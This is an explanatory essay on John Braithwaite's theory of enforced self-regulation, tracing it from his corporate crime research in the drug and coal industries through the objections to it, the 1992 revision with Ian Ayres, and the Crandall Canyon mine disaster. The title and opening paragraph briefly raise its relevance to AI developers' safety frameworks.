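# John Braithwaite's theory of enforced self-regulation: its origins in corporate crime research and its use for AI safety frameworks

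## The studies of drug companies and coal mines behind the idea

Under enforced self-regulation, each company must write rules for its own conduct, which a public agency approves or sends back. The company polices the rules under public audit, and breaking them is an offence. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed the scheme in the *Michigan Law Review* article *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), with fields such as drug manufacture, mine safety, pollution and company accounts in mind. More recently, lawmakers have required developers of artificial intelligence to write their own safety frameworks, which state which severe risks a developer tests for and what safeguards it applies. This raises the question of how closely those laws follow Braithwaite's scheme.

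Braithwaite was thirty when the article came out. He had earned a doctorate in sociology at the University of Queensland in 1977, according to the Balzan Foundation's *Bio-bibliography*, and worked as a criminologist at the Australian Institute of Criminology, a research body in Canberra. Much of his early work dealt with ordinary crime, including work on prison education, delinquency and a national survey of crime victims. But he had also published a study of used-car fraud in 1978, and by 1980 he was writing about how large companies exploit the law.

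### Corporate crime and the two existing ways of controlling it

Braithwaite defined corporate crime as conduct by a corporation, or by individuals acting on its behalf, "that is proscribed and punishable by law". This includes conduct punishable only by civil penalties. Here he followed the American sociologist Edwin Sutherland, author of *White Collar Crime* (1949). Statutes often let the authorities bring either civil or criminal proceedings over the same act, so limiting the definition to criminal convictions would be arbitrary and would favour companies with the power to keep their cases in the civil courts. The definition excludes conduct for which a company owes its victims damages but faces no penalty.

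Much of the conduct that Braithwaite counted as punishable was never punished. In *The Underbelly of the Drug Industry*, a review of Braithwaite's book on drug companies, the journalist Russell Mokhiber (1984) noted how few successful prosecutions the book contains. One of its cases is thalidomide, a tranquillizer that its makers sold in the 1950s as safe for pregnant women. The drug harmed about 8,000 children, many born without arms or legs. A West German prosecutor charged the manufacturer, Chemie Grünenthal. After more than two years of trial, the court dropped the charges with the prosecution's consent, and the company paid $31 million to the German children. For Braithwaite, the lack of a conviction did not settle whether marketing the drug was a crime. A drawback of his wide definition is that it leaves the researcher to judge whether conduct broke the law in cases that no court decided.

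The usual answer to such conduct was direct regulation, in which government writes rules for a whole industry and sends its own inspectors to check compliance. Braithwaite thought the state could never afford to do this properly. He cited the sociologists Marshall Clinard and Peter Yeager, who judged that even doubling enforcement budgets would leave agencies far short of what they needed. He also used figures from the American securities trade. In 1968 the dealers' own association inspected 45 percent of its members, about eight times the 5.5 percent of non-member dealers that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, inspected in 1969. The comparison is rough because the years and the dealers differ.

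More inspectors would not have solved the problem of proof. In *On Theory and Action for Corporate Crime Control* (1982), Braithwaite and the American criminologist Gilbert Geis argued that corporate suspects are easier to find than burglars, but their crimes are less obvious and their guilt is hard to prove. If a worker falls ill because of a breach of health rules, the suspect is the employer. But the law and the accounts are complicated, every manager can blame another, and scientific evidence yields probabilities, while a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. One of their examples was a scaffolding collapse that killed 51 workers of the firm Research-Cottrell. A government lawyer told one of them that the breach of safety regulations and the deaths were clear, but it was difficult to prove that the breach had caused the deaths.

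The rules themselves were another weak point, because detailed rules can keep companies from adopting better techniques. Braithwaite gave the example of a ladder in *The Limits of Economism in Controlling Harmful Corporate Conduct* (1982). A rule that rungs must be at least an inch thick prohibits a ladder made of lighter, stronger material, while a rule that they must bear 400 pounds allows it. Vague rules, on the other hand, are hard to enforce. Company law in most countries required "true and fair" accounts, but accountants disagree about what that means, so a company on trial could easily find an eminent one to defend its books.

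Some economists wanted to replace punishment with a tax on harm, charged per injury or per unit of effluent. Braithwaite accepted a limited role for such taxes, but he objected that they work only after the damage is done and that no one could calculate the right rate. Companies would also evade them, so tax investigators would simply replace safety inspectors. Politics made stricter enforcement unlikely too. Braithwaite and Geis collected remarks by advisers to Ronald Reagan, the newly elected US president, that suggested a softer line on white-collar crime.

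That left voluntary self-regulation, in which firms or trade associations write and police their own rules with no legal duty to do so. Braithwaite thought companies were often more capable than government of controlling their own conduct, but not necessarily more willing. A voluntary programme will stop violations that cost the company money and those that make no financial difference. It will even stop some profitable ones, if management thinks a habit of obeying the rules is worth more in the long run. One quality control director had thrown away a batch of drugs that was slightly too strong to impress on his staff that specifications mattered, although the authorities would probably have missed the fault. Braithwaite expected management to ignore its own inspectors' recommendations about other profitable violations.

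The MER/29 case shows how ineffective voluntary restraint could be. Richardson-Merrell sold the drug in the early 1960s to lower cholesterol. An estimated 300,000 Americans took it, and its side effects included baldness and damage to the skin and eyes. Two competitors had tested the drug and found it dangerous. They had no industry body to report to, so they warned only Richardson-Merrell, which ignored them. Braithwaite thought a self-regulation programme run by the trade association might have averted the disaster, but only as an addition to government control.

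### The interviews and the mine disasters

Braithwaite's evidence came from about four years of research, some of it with the Australian law professor Brent Fisse. Between them they interviewed over 200 senior executives in fifty transnational companies, as well as many government officials. Braithwaite drew on three studies of how such companies write and enforce their own rules: the drug industry study, one with Fisse on how bad publicity affects corporate offenders, and a 1981 report on the Australian business elite's views of regulation. Because he often promised confidentiality in return for candour, he left most of his informants unnamed, so nobody else can check what they told him.

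The drug study was the largest source for the article. Braithwaite published it as *Corporate Crime in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1984), based on interviews with 131 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Mexico and Guatemala. By Mokhiber's count, they worked for 32 corporations. Braithwaite found bribery of officials, fraud in the safety testing of drugs, unsafe manufacturing and false advertising. He argued that poor countries suffered most, because transnational companies could avoid the stricter laws of rich countries by moving their activities. His cases include fraudulent tests by the laboratory firm Industrial Bio-Test in the 1970s and Abbott Laboratories' sale of defective intravenous solutions in the 1960s.

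Braithwaite attributed this to executives acting out roles that the organization defines, rather than to bad character. He also argued, as Mokhiber reports, that the law can rehabilitate a corporation more easily than a person, because an organization chart is easier to rearrange than a human psyche. This helps explain why he looked for a remedy in how companies organize their own inspection and discipline.

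In 1985, Braithwaite published *To Punish or Persuade*, a study of 39 coal mine disasters. He concluded that corporate crime, rather than human error or unstoppable forces of nature, was largely responsible for the disasters, and that a mixture of punishment and education could reduce injuries to miners. This study probably did not help to produce the 1982 proposal, and is better read as later work on the same problem. The 1982 article used mining regulations, recent court cases and interviews with American mine safety officials, but it did not mention the 39 disasters, and the two forthcoming books it announced were about drugs and publicity.

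Braithwaite's evidence on coal by 1982 included injury figures from a presidential commission's 1980 report. Westmoreland Coal had 21 lost-workday injuries per 200,000 hours worked in its 29 underground mines, while United States Steel had 3 in its 28. The same federal safety law applied to both companies, so the sevenfold difference must have come from the mines themselves or from how each company ran them.

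### What he saw inside the companies

Some of the more reputable drug companies had what Braithwaite called a compliance group, a team of internal inspectors who checked the company's factories against its quality rules. Braithwaite could compare their work with the government's at one Australian plant, the subsidiary of an American firm. Headquarters sent inspectors twice a year, normally three of them, who arrived unannounced and stayed for over a week. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew he was coming.

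The internal inspectors also knew more. Many had doctorates, they knew the firm's products, and they could ask questions that an outsider could not. An American executive said his company told its officers to answer only what inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, asked them, while the company's own compliance staff "can ask anyone anything and expect an answer". But a production manager in Guatemala called the auditors from headquarters "a pain in the ass" when asked whether he saw them as part of his team.

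They could also set traps. At one company, nearly every drug sample tested in the laboratory came out at full strength. The quality assurance manager suspected that staff who got a reading of 80 percent would assume a mistake and write down 100 without repeating the test. So from time to time he "spiked" the samples with understrength product to see who would catch it, and those who missed it could lose their jobs. Government inspectors had no legal power to do this. At another company, a medical director suspected a scientist of running 10 trials of a drug and inventing the other 90. He could quietly check how many animals had left the store and how much of the drug was gone, before the scientist had time to pour the unused drug down the sink.

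These stories show what internal inspectors can do, but not how often they do it. They come from executives who had reason to think well of their own systems, at companies that Braithwaite ranked among the better ones. The careful quality manager worked in the same industry that had produced the MER/29 fraud.

Braithwaite concluded that drug companies keep two kinds of records: one for use inside the firm that assigns guilt, and one for outsiders that obscures it. This is the most important finding for his proposal. A company can generally find out who was responsible when it wants to, but it gives prosecutors a confused account of committees and misunderstood instructions. Some firms even arranged in advance who would take the blame. Two of the American executives he interviewed held the position of "vice-president responsible for going to jail", a detail from the 1984 book that Joel Lexchin,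 a Canadian doctor who writes on drug policy, has repeated. Braithwaite thought direct regulation encouraged these practices, because a clear record of who decided what gives prosecutors someone to charge.

It could also weaken a company's own sense of duty. A senior Australian executive told Braithwaite that if the executive's firm fudged a research result, it was the health department's job to find out. Braithwaite therefore wanted to keep the knowledge and reach of internal inspectors but stop management from quietly overruling them.

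### Laws that already enforced private rules

Braithwaite denied that his proposal was radical, since each part of it had a precedent in existing law. One part, public enforcement of rules that companies had written themselves, was already used in aviation everywhere. Before flying a new route, an airline proposed the flight path, approach altitudes and survival equipment. The national authority approved these and punished violations, which in Australia could lead to prison.

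American coal mining offered a more developed example. Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, a mine operator or the miners' representative could petition the Secretary of Labor to change a mandatory safety standard for one mine. The Secretary could agree if another method would always protect the miners at least as well, or if the standard would make that mine less safe. By 1982 the Mine Safety and Health Administration had granted about 600 petitions, each taking roughly three person-days. In a few instances, companies had to pay civil fines for breaking the special standards they had requested. Officials told Braithwaite that citations were rare because companies felt committed to rules they had sought. Citations could also have been rare because inspectors seldom checked.

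Operators also submitted their own plans for ventilation, dust control and roof support. Roof falls killed more miners than any other kind of accident, and the regulations gave criteria for several standard techniques, such as bolting the roof. An operator could depart from those criteria if it convinced the agency's district manager that its own design would protect miners at least as well. Most plans took a couple of person-days to approve, but an innovative one could take thirty. Miners had some say, and officials recalled cases in which local protests had forced the agency to withdraw its approval of a roof plan.

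Breaking an approved plan could lead to a criminal conviction, and from December 1979 several cases were based partly on such violations. In one, which ended in a plea in April 1981, an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company received sixty days in prison for failing to follow the roof control plan that the Labor Department had approved. The roof had fallen, killing one miner and injuring another. As far as Braithwaite knew, no other executive had gone to prison for breaking rules that a company had written and the government had ratified.

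A coal mining official told Braithwaite that the last four major American mine disasters "could be attributed to a weak plan". Braithwaite took this as a reason to centre regulation on the overall plan, and blamed the disasters on poor execution. But the remark can also count against his argument, because if the agency had approved those weak plans, its approval had failed to protect the miners.

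Environmental law had two variants of the idea. Companies that handled oil had to write a plan for preventing spills and faced civil penalties of $5,000 a day for departing from it. The Environmental Protection Agency reviewed the plan only after a spill; until then, an engineer's certificate was enough. Braithwaite observed that this law went further than his proposal, since it punished breaches of private rules that no agency had ratified. In the other case, a federal appeals court upheld penalties against Chrysler for building cars that differed from the specifications in its approved application, even though Chrysler argued that the cars still met the federal emission limits.

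### Laws that already required internal policing

The other part of the scheme was private enforcement that government requires and monitors. Braithwaite's main example was the FDA's 1978 rules on good laboratory practice. They followed allegations that drug companies had replaced test animals that fell ill during experiments, which made the drugs look safer than they were. The rules required every drug-testing laboratory to keep strict records and have a quality assurance unit to police its work. The unit had to send its reports to the head of the study and the company's management. Managers could no longer claim that nobody had told them, because not knowing about a violation the unit had discovered was itself an offence.

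The FDA then had to decide whether to read those reports. Industry argued that a unit would stop being frank and start writing for the public if it expected officials to see its findings and consumer groups to obtain them under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency accepted this argument. Its inspectors would check that the unit existed and had working systems, but as a matter of policy they would not ask for its findings or the corrective action it had recommended. A court could still order a company to hand them over. Braithwaite called the problem "very knotty" and preferred a different rule, under which routine reports would stay private but the agency would learn whenever management refused to act on them.

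Coal mines had internal inspectors as well. Within the three hours before each shift, a miner designated as examiner checked the air, roof supports and conveyors, and wrote down any hazard in a book. Government inspectors read the book and cited a recorded violation only if it still existed. Examiners regularly recorded serious violations, and Braithwaite offered this as an answer to readers who doubted that employees would report on their employer. He knew of no examiner whom the authorities had prosecuted for failing to report a violation.

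An American coal mine in 1982 might have had both its own legally binding roof plan and an employee who inspected the roof before every shift. That employee made a quick check for serious dangers, and nobody expected him to audit systematically whether the operator was obeying the law. The drug laboratories had proper internal auditors, but they enforced the government's rules. Braithwaite found legally binding company rules and internal auditing in use in a variety of fields, but no scheme that combined them.

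## The 1982 proposal: how it works and what can be said against it

Braithwaite combined the two parts in a single procedure, which begins with a legal duty on each company to write rules that fit its own circumstances. A company might try to avoid the scheme by not writing any rules, so he suggested a heavier penalty for having no rules than for breaking them.

Citizens' groups and other interested parties can comment on a company's rules before the regulatory agency ratifies them or sends them back. Braithwaite wanted this even though outside participation slows decisions. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission took six months on average to approve construction of a nuclear power plant when only the applicant took part, and 29 months when an outside party had full standing.

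The legislature limits what the agency may ratify by setting overarching standards, the minimum that every company's rules must meet. For coal mines, Congress could forbid the agency to approve any rules that did not promise better safety than the 1977 mine safety act guaranteed. It could order the agency to halve deaths and injuries by a certain year. Or it could base the standard on the best companies. Five of the twenty largest coal producers had fewer than 6 lost-workday injuries per 200,000 hours, and the agency would approve only rules it expected to bring a company below that rate. Standards of this kind are hard to apply because officials would have to predict an injury rate from a rulebook. A fixed limit is easier to apply, and for pollution Braithwaite suggested that the legislature define a level of ecological threat that was intolerable in all circumstances.

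### Policing the rules

The company's compliance group enforces the ratified rules and recommends discipline for those who break them. Its director should answer to the chief executive or an audit committee of the board rather than to production or sales managers, who have targets to meet. In a company with several subsidiaries, headquarters compliance staff would hire and fire the local compliance heads and set their bonuses.

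Some American drug companies already had a similar arrangement. The quality control director signed a decision on each batch, and only the company's president could overrule it, and only in writing. Braithwaite thought presidents would rarely do so. Destroying a batch is a serious setback for a plant manager but a minor matter for a president, who would be foolish to risk the blame for injured customers.

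If management leaves a violation uncorrected, or refuses to discipline the people responsible, the compliance director must report this to the agency, and failing to do so is a crime. The director might also have to sign a declaration every quarter that the company had corrected or reported each violation the compliance group had found. Braithwaite considered a weaker duty to report only to the board or its outside directors, but he thought a duty to report to the agency would do most to stop managers from ignoring their own inspectors.

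Braithwaite expected most managers to give way rather than risk an investigation and bad publicity. His example was Kepone, a chemical that earned Allied Chemical only $600,000 a year in profit. Releasing it illegally into the James River cost the company almost $30 million in fines, legal fees, settlements and restitution. The chief executive did not know what Kepone was until the scandal broke. Braithwaite had little doubt that an internal group threatening to report the violations would have forced the company to correct them. But he was judging with hindsight, and managers who thought detection unlikely might have taken the risk.

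The agency's inspectors mainly audit the compliance group. They check that it is independent and competent, and they count how many offenders each company has disciplined and how severely. They also occasionally spot-check factories or mines to see whether the group is missing violations. The agency focuses its prosecutions on companies that undermine their own inspectors.

### The case for company-specific rules

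Braithwaite used company accounts to illustrate the model. Legislatures could require "true and fair" accounts, a standard too vague to enforce, or write detailed rules that could not suit both a bank and a manufacturer. Under his scheme, each company would write accounting rules that suited its own business but still allowed acceptable comparison with other companies. Once the agency had ratified the rules, investors could read them, and any departure from them would count as unacceptable accounting and be punishable by law.

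Suppose a machinery maker's rules say it may record a sale only after the machine has left the factory. A prosecutor who finds a sale recorded for December and a delivery note dated January has most of the evidence needed. The company can no longer defend itself by having an eminent accountant testify that its practice was fair. The difficulty moves to the earlier stage, when officials ratify the rules and must notice if a precise rule is also a lenient one. They must also keep thousands of rulebooks similar enough for investors to compare companies, and Braithwaite did not explain how.

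Rules written for one company could also be shorter, since they would not have to cover every kind of business. A self-employed chemicals wholesaler does not need the same environmental rules as a company like Dow or DuPont. Executives at leading drug companies complained that the FDA's uniform rules sometimes forced them to use what they considered second-best methods. In Australia, health officials wanted meat packers to wash their floors regularly, while safety officials wanted the floors dry because workers carried knives. Braithwaite would have let each slaughterhouse propose its own solution in consultation with its employees.

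He also expected such rules to change faster. If researchers discovered a new industrial carcinogen, the agency could require every company to write stricter rules at once. Companies willing to act would start following theirs while the agency argued with the rest, whereas under direct regulation everyone waits for the final text. He added that the agency could be flexible with one company without setting a precedent for others. The claim about precedent seems too optimistic, because he also wanted a public register of company rules. A company could look up what the agency had accepted from a competitor and ask for the same.

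Braithwaite thought companies would be more committed to rules they had written themselves, and he cited research showing that people accept decisions more readily when they have taken part in them. He admitted that the effect would be weaker if the agency rejected a company's first draft and made it adopt something else. The company would also pay for most of the inspection. He considered this fair and efficient, because the price of a product would then include the cost of controlling the harm done in making it.

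The last main argument was that internal inspectors detect more wrongdoing than government inspectors do, and that a company can discipline an employee without proving guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Braithwaite did not expect compliance groups to send many cases to court. But when management defied a group, its reports would give prosecutors strong evidence and show which insiders to call as witnesses.

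### Why a stricter uniform rule can do worse

Braithwaite borrowed a further argument from *Optimal Standards with Incomplete Enforcement* (1979), by the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser. A firm compares the cost of obeying a standard with the expected penalty for disobeying it, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. As the government tightens the standard, the cost of obeying rises steeply while the expected penalty hardly changes, so more firms disobey. The firms that still obey perform better, but beyond some point, tightening the standard makes the overall result worse.

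In a hypothetical example, a new plant and an old plant each emit 100 units of a pollutant, and the expected penalty for breaking the emissions rule is $10 million. Cutting 50 units costs the new plant $4 million and the old one $9 million, so both obey a rule that requires it. If the rule instead requires a cut of 70 units, which costs the new plant $6 million and the old one $15 million, the old plant saves money by breaking the rule.

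| Required cut | New plant emits | Old plant emits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units at both plants | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 70 units at both plants | 30 | 100 | 130 |
| 70 at the new plant, 50 at the old | 30 | 50 | 80 |

The stricter uniform rule produces more pollution than the milder one, and separate rules produce the least. Braithwaite noted that American law already set stricter standards for new cars and factories than for old ones.

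Regulation can also backfire when many people disobey it. Cohen (1998), in *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Policy*, cites an estimate that banning the legal disposal of used oil and requiring its reuse or recycling would significantly increase illegal dumping, which is more hazardous than legal disposal.

But the argument depends on the penalty being the same for small and large violations. Heyes (2000) explains in *Implementing Environmental Regulation* that the level of the penalty affects whether a firm breaks the rule, but how far it breaks the rule depends only on how the penalty grows with the violation. Under a flat penalty, once the old plant has decided to disobey, it has no reason to make even a partial cut.

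Suppose instead that the expected penalty is $250,000 for each unit above the limit, and that the plants can cut only 0, 50 or 70 units. Under the strict uniform rule, doing nothing would cost the old plant $17.5 million, and full compliance would cost it $15 million. Cutting 50 units would cost $9 million plus $5 million in expected penalties, or $14 million, so the old plant would cut 50. The new plant would comply fully. Total emissions would be 80 units, the same as with separate rules.

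Jones (1989), in *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited*, showed that the economists' recommendation of milder standards depends on the shape of the penalty. She concluded that agencies short of resources should set stricter standards under the inspection and penalty policies in then-recent American environmental statutes. Another weakness of Braithwaite's version is that the agency must know what each plant would have to spend in order to set separate rules, and the best source is the owner, who has every reason to exaggerate.

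### Objections and replies

An agency that must approve separate rules for every company could have far more work. Braithwaite replied that each company's rules would be simpler to write and check than a rule for the whole economy, and that mine safety officials had coped. The mine petitions had taken about 1,800 person-days in all, roughly two officials working full-time over the period, and most mine plans were quicker to approve. Companies could copy rules from each other or adapt a model supplied by the agency or a trade association, and junior officials could approve routine rules.

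The figures show that approval can be cheap, but mostly for rules that are barely tailored to the company. About 90 percent of the dust control plans were agency questionnaires that the company filled in. The novel plans, which are the best argument for the scheme, took far longer to approve. The petitions usually changed particular safety standards, so they are weak evidence of what it would cost to approve a company's entire rulebook. Braithwaite called it a guess that simpler rules would save more than the extra scrutiny cost, and he relied on cheaper enforcement to cover any shortfall.

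Approving rules with little scrutiny can also be dangerous. In 1979 an Air New Zealand plane crashed in Antarctica with 257 people aboard. Braithwaite thought the accident happened partly because officials had not examined an unusual route closely enough. This is a reason for the agency to spend more time on unusual rules, but it must first identify them.

Another worry was that business would capture the agency. National campaigners may fight a weak national standard, but they are unlikely to contest one factory's permit. Braithwaite answered that local people sometimes will, as miners had done over roof plans. This reply works where the people at risk know about the danger and have some organization, but less well for drugs or accounts, where the potential victims are scattered and may not know that they have been harmed. Much of his protection against capture comes from uniform rules,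 because he accepted that some matters should not be open to local bargaining. He thought the maximum level of coal dust, for example, should be set nationally, and that a mine that could not meet it should close.

Braithwaite was least confident about the risk that companies would write rules they could evade. Company lawyers would study the draft more closely than any official could, and the agency would approve some provisions before it understood their effect. He conceded that there was no satisfactory answer, except that business finds ways around every system of control. Business already influenced the government's rules too. An official of the British drug manufacturers' association told him that its offices wrote many of the regulations. He suspected that simple rules under a company's control would be no easier to evade than complex rules written by government, but said only research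 could settle the question. The comparison is reasonable, but it assumes that companies would keep their rules simple, and a company looking for loopholes would have good reason to make them complicated.

In an appendix, Braithwaite suggested that companies could supplement their rules with "corporate case law", in which senior executives would give written decisions on ethical dilemmas and the agency could review and overturn those decisions. He did not advocate introducing it immediately.

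#### Can the compliance group be independent?

Readers of Braithwaite's early drafts worried most about the compliance group. He replied that he had seen such groups in drug companies win battles against executives who put profit first. The groups' staff gained prestige and promotion by finding problems. He also thought the critics exaggerated the power of chief executives, who need their departments' cooperation and cannot keep antagonizing them. On safety matters, union or worker representatives could join the group for short terms, so that management would not have time to win them over.

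Braithwaite admitted that no arrangement could guarantee independence. Managers who cannot cut the compliance group's budget can still refuse its travel requests or give it bad offices. The director's duty to report helps when management openly defies a recommendation, but a director who never makes an unwelcome recommendation has nothing to report. Management and the director could also agree on a milder recommendation before anyone wrote it down. Only the agency's audits and spot checks could uncover this, so the reply to the objection succeeds only if the agency keeps enough skilled inspectors of its own.

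Employees might suffer from the opposite problem, a group too eager to punish. The scheme would reward companies that disciplined many people, and private employers need not give the accused a public hearing or respect a right to silence. Braithwaite rejected the general charge that he was giving corporations too much power, since companies already fired and demoted people under their own policies and the agency could now veto those policies. He hoped that formal rules would bring formal protections for employees, but did not make those protections a condition of ratification.

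A simpler objection is that small firms could not afford an independent compliance group. Braithwaite therefore kept government inspection for them and suggested that medium-sized firms might choose between the two. A small firm could still write its own rules, pick a standard package from the agency or copy another company's rules from the public register. This answers the objection but leaves a large part of the economy under government inspection, including the fly-by-night operators most likely to break the law.

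### What the agency may read

Braithwaite would keep the compliance group's routine reports confidential as long as management followed the group's advice, so that the group would report frankly. Government inspectors could still prosecute any offence they found on their own.

Under FDA policy, the secrecy of a company's internal quality audits depends on the kind of investigation, regardless of whether management acted on the advice in them. According to a policy guide from FDA (2007), inspectors still do not read these audits on routine visits, but they can obtain them in litigation, under a search warrant or in certain inspections prompted by a specific concern. The agency may also ask a company to certify in writing that it has done its audits and taken any necessary corrective action. This resembles Braithwaite's quarterly declaration, but the policy does not require a compliance director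 to tell the agency when management refuses to act.

The agency has since dropped this protection for makers of medical devices. Its inspectors have been able to read these companies' internal audits since February 2, 2026, according to *Quality Management System Regulation*, FDA's questions and answers on the new rule. Several commenters had objected to the change, arguing that secrecy kept the reports complete and useful. In FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), the agency replied that device makers already had to show such records to other regulators, so the change would not burden them much. That reply did not settle whether auditors write less frankly when officials can read their reports. Drug-testing laboratories kept their exemption, at least in the text of the regulation that FindLaw published in January 2025. Comparing internal audits in the two industries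 might now test Braithwaite's assumption about candour.

### Penalties, intent and the constitution

Braithwaite did not offer a finished bill, and he left open how the legislature should set penalties. A fine large enough to deter a company may be more than it can pay, as the American law professor John Coffee showed in *No Soul to Damn* (1981). If a crime would earn a company $1 million and the chance of getting caught is 8 percent, the fine must reach $12.5 million to cancel the expected gain. A company worth $10 million cannot pay that. If the chance of getting caught were 25 percent, a $4 million fine would be enough. Enforced self-regulation could therefore make smaller fines effective if it led to more convictions, but not if companies dealt with nearly all their offences internally. Heyes describes how some large companies also limit what they can lose by putting their riskiest activities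 into subsidiaries with few assets. Such a subsidiary might also be too small to have its own compliance group.

Another gap in the proposal concerned intent. Many corporate offences require proof that someone acted knowingly or wilfully, and Coffee thought this was very hard to prove for breaches of regulations. A company that writes its own rules could make it even harder by defining intent narrowly. Braithwaite asked how legislation could prevent this, but did not propose a method.

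He also left the constitutional question to later work, because he thought it too early for a detailed study of whether courts would accept a whole system of criminal law drafted by companies. In 1936 the US Supreme Court had struck down a law that let coal producers set prices, wages and working conditions for their industry. Part of the concern in such cases is that companies may end up regulating their competitors. That concern has less force under enforced self-regulation, because each company would write rules only for itself and a public agency would have the final say. Braithwaite could also point out that pollution permits already differed from one factory to the next and that people could go to prison for violating them, although government, rather than the companies, set the conditions in those permits.

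## Revision and evidence, 1992 to the present

Braithwaite reworked the proposal with Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist. Their 1992 book, *Responsive Regulation*, is about the mix of private and public regulation and includes an expanded version of the 1982 article as a chapter. They did not claim that enforced self-regulation was the best strategy, or even a desirable one in most circumstances.

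The book's central idea is a pyramid of strategies. At the base, an agency leaves an industry to regulate itself. If that fails, the agency moves up to more intrusive strategies, with tough punishment at the top, and it moves back down when the industry improves. Ayres and Braithwaite thought governments had plenty of experience with the top and the bottom but needed new ideas for the middle, where the book places enforced self-regulation. A firm that failed to propose adequate rules could expect the state to impose harsher, less tailored ones. The main threat to a company in 1982 had been prosecution, but under the pyramid it could also lose the chance to write its own rules.

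Agencies also had to reward good conduct, which they sometimes failed to do. In 1979 the drug company SmithKline found contaminants in two of its nasal sprays, told the FDA and recalled 1.2 million bottles. Its executives said they felt discouraged when an FDA press release gave the impression that the agency had found the problem and forced the recall.

Ayres and Braithwaite described the model as a form of subcontracting. Government can delegate the jobs of writing rules, checking compliance and punishing offenders to a firm, separately or together. They warned that a government might do this merely to save itself money. If a product test costs a firm and an agency the same amount, making the firm pay for it is a hidden tax. A legislature short of funds may choose self-regulation even where public inspection would cost society less.

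They also distinguished the model from co-regulation, in which an industry association regulates its members with some government oversight or approval. In Australia, the retailers' association negotiated a code for computerized supermarket checkouts with the trade regulator and consumer groups. A customer who found an item wrongly priced at the checkout got it free, so customers could enforce the code. In Britain, industry and professional associations wrote and enforced most of the rules for financial services, but the state could rewrite them. An agency has to judge one set of rules for a whole industry under co-regulation, but a set for each firm under enforced self-regulation. The success of an industry code is therefore weak evidence that the firm-by-firm version would work.

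### Outside groups, default rules and small firms

Under the 1982 proposal, citizens' groups could comment on draft rules and worker representatives could join the compliance group. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a larger role for outsiders. Public interest groups, including unions, would sit on a company's inspection group where feasible and would learn when management had overruled the compliance director. This was meant to prevent capture, since an agency that cooperates closely with a company may start to serve the company's interests, and a third party with the same information can raise the alarm.

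Worker representatives might also make better inspectors. A construction worker told the researcher Joseph Rees that he lost his temper when the safety engineer corrected him, because the engineer was "just not one of us". A labour representative said he could be much harsher with the same workers without causing lasting resentment.

No international agency regulated infant formula manufacturers in the 1980s, so outside campaigners against abusive marketing in effect approved the companies' own rules and enforced them through bad publicity and boycotts. Ayres and Braithwaite still did not expect consumer representatives to match the influence of industry experts on technical committees. They hoped that consumer groups could become credible watchdogs, and thought that some would need public funding to do it.

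Ayres and Braithwaite also added default rules, which apply to any firm that does not write its own and spare small firms the cost of drafting. In some fields, they thought, the default should contain what most firms would have agreed to anyway. But where the people protected by the rules have little power, they wanted a strict default, even if it suited only a minority of firms. The agency and a public interest group could negotiate this default, and a firm would join the talks only if it wanted something different. The agency would then examine the firm's reasons closely.

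A strict default gives companies a reason to write their own rules. Braithwaite had earlier relied on a heavy penalty for companies that had none. The authors did not discuss one drawback of a strict default, which is that the agency must judge many more rulebooks if the default is harsh enough to drive every firm to write its own.

Ayres and Braithwaite conceded that government inspectors are sometimes more efficient than a firm's own. One reason is that some firms are small. Another is that government inspectors move from firm to firm and can pass on good ideas, while internal inspectors see only one company. For both reasons, Ayres and Braithwaite thought direct government monitoring was better in nursing homes, which Braithwaite was then studying.

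### Crandall Canyon and the approval of a bad plan

American mine plans were Braithwaite's most developed example of rules that companies write and an agency approves. Two later disasters show how such a system can fail.

On August 6, 2007, pillars of coal burst at the Crandall Canyon mine in Utah and killed six miners. Another burst ten days later killed three rescuers. The company had been retreat mining, which means removing the pillars that hold up the roof while working back toward the entrance. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) had approved the roof control plan for this work.

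*MSHA Could Not Show It Made the Right Decision* (2008), an audit by the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General, called the agency negligent. The agency's manual listed 20 controls for reviewing plans, but the district office's procedures left out 12 of them, including comments from local inspectors and miners' representatives. The roof control supervisor said he never used the district's technical checklist. He relied on experience and regarded roof control as unique to each mine. Fitting rules to each mine was supposed to be a strength of the system, but here it became a reason to have no written criteria. The regulations gave the district manager no guidance on how to establish that an unusual plan would maintain "effective control" of the roof.

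The company based its plan on computer modelling by the engineering firm Agapito Associates. A first-year engineer at the agency also ran a model and found inconsistencies. Agency staff then met the company and accepted Agapito's results without recording why. After the disaster, the federal research institute that produced the modelling software concluded that Agapito had overstated the coal's strength, and called its analysis "very unconservative".

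In March 2007 a burst had already forced the company to abandon a nearby section of the mine. The company told the agency about the burst but not how severe the damage was. An engineering report that the agency received in May mentioned "heavy damage", but officials approved the removal of pillars in the next section on June 15. Two days earlier, a mine official had emailed the supervisor that people at a staff meeting were all asking when the approval would come. The auditors could not determine whether the company had received special treatment, because the district had kept too few records of its other reviews to compare.

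Teaster and Pavlovich (2008), both retired MSHA managers, reached similar conclusions in *Independent Review of MSHA's Actions at Crandall Canyon Mine*. They criticized the agency for evaluating the engineering data inadequately and failing to consider the March burst properly, and noted that the district had not asked the agency's own technical specialists for help.

The Inspector General's auditors did not try to establish the cause of the collapse, but MSHA's *Crandall Canyon Accident Investigation* attributed it to an inadequate mine design based on Agapito's flawed analysis. It also found that the company had misled MSHA about the March burst and had mined coal where the approved plan prohibited it. MSHA fined the company about $1.6 million and Agapito $220,000. A Senate committee report urged the Secretary of Labor to refer the case for prosecution, according to the Center for Effective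 Government's *Reports Highlight MSHA's Failures at Crandall Canyon Mine*. MSHA had an interest in blaming the companies, but if the design was unsafe, MSHA was wrong to approve it.

Ratification therefore failed first, since the pillars would have been unsafe even if the company had followed the plan exactly. Internal policing failed when the company broke the plan and concealed the extent of the damage. Public inspection also failed when an inspector who visited in March stayed out of the damaged area because the company intended to seal it, and then marked the roof plan as adequate. Braithwaite had expected companies to write better rules because they know more about their own operations. At Crandall Canyon the agency depended on the company for that knowledge, and the company had a reason to withhold it.

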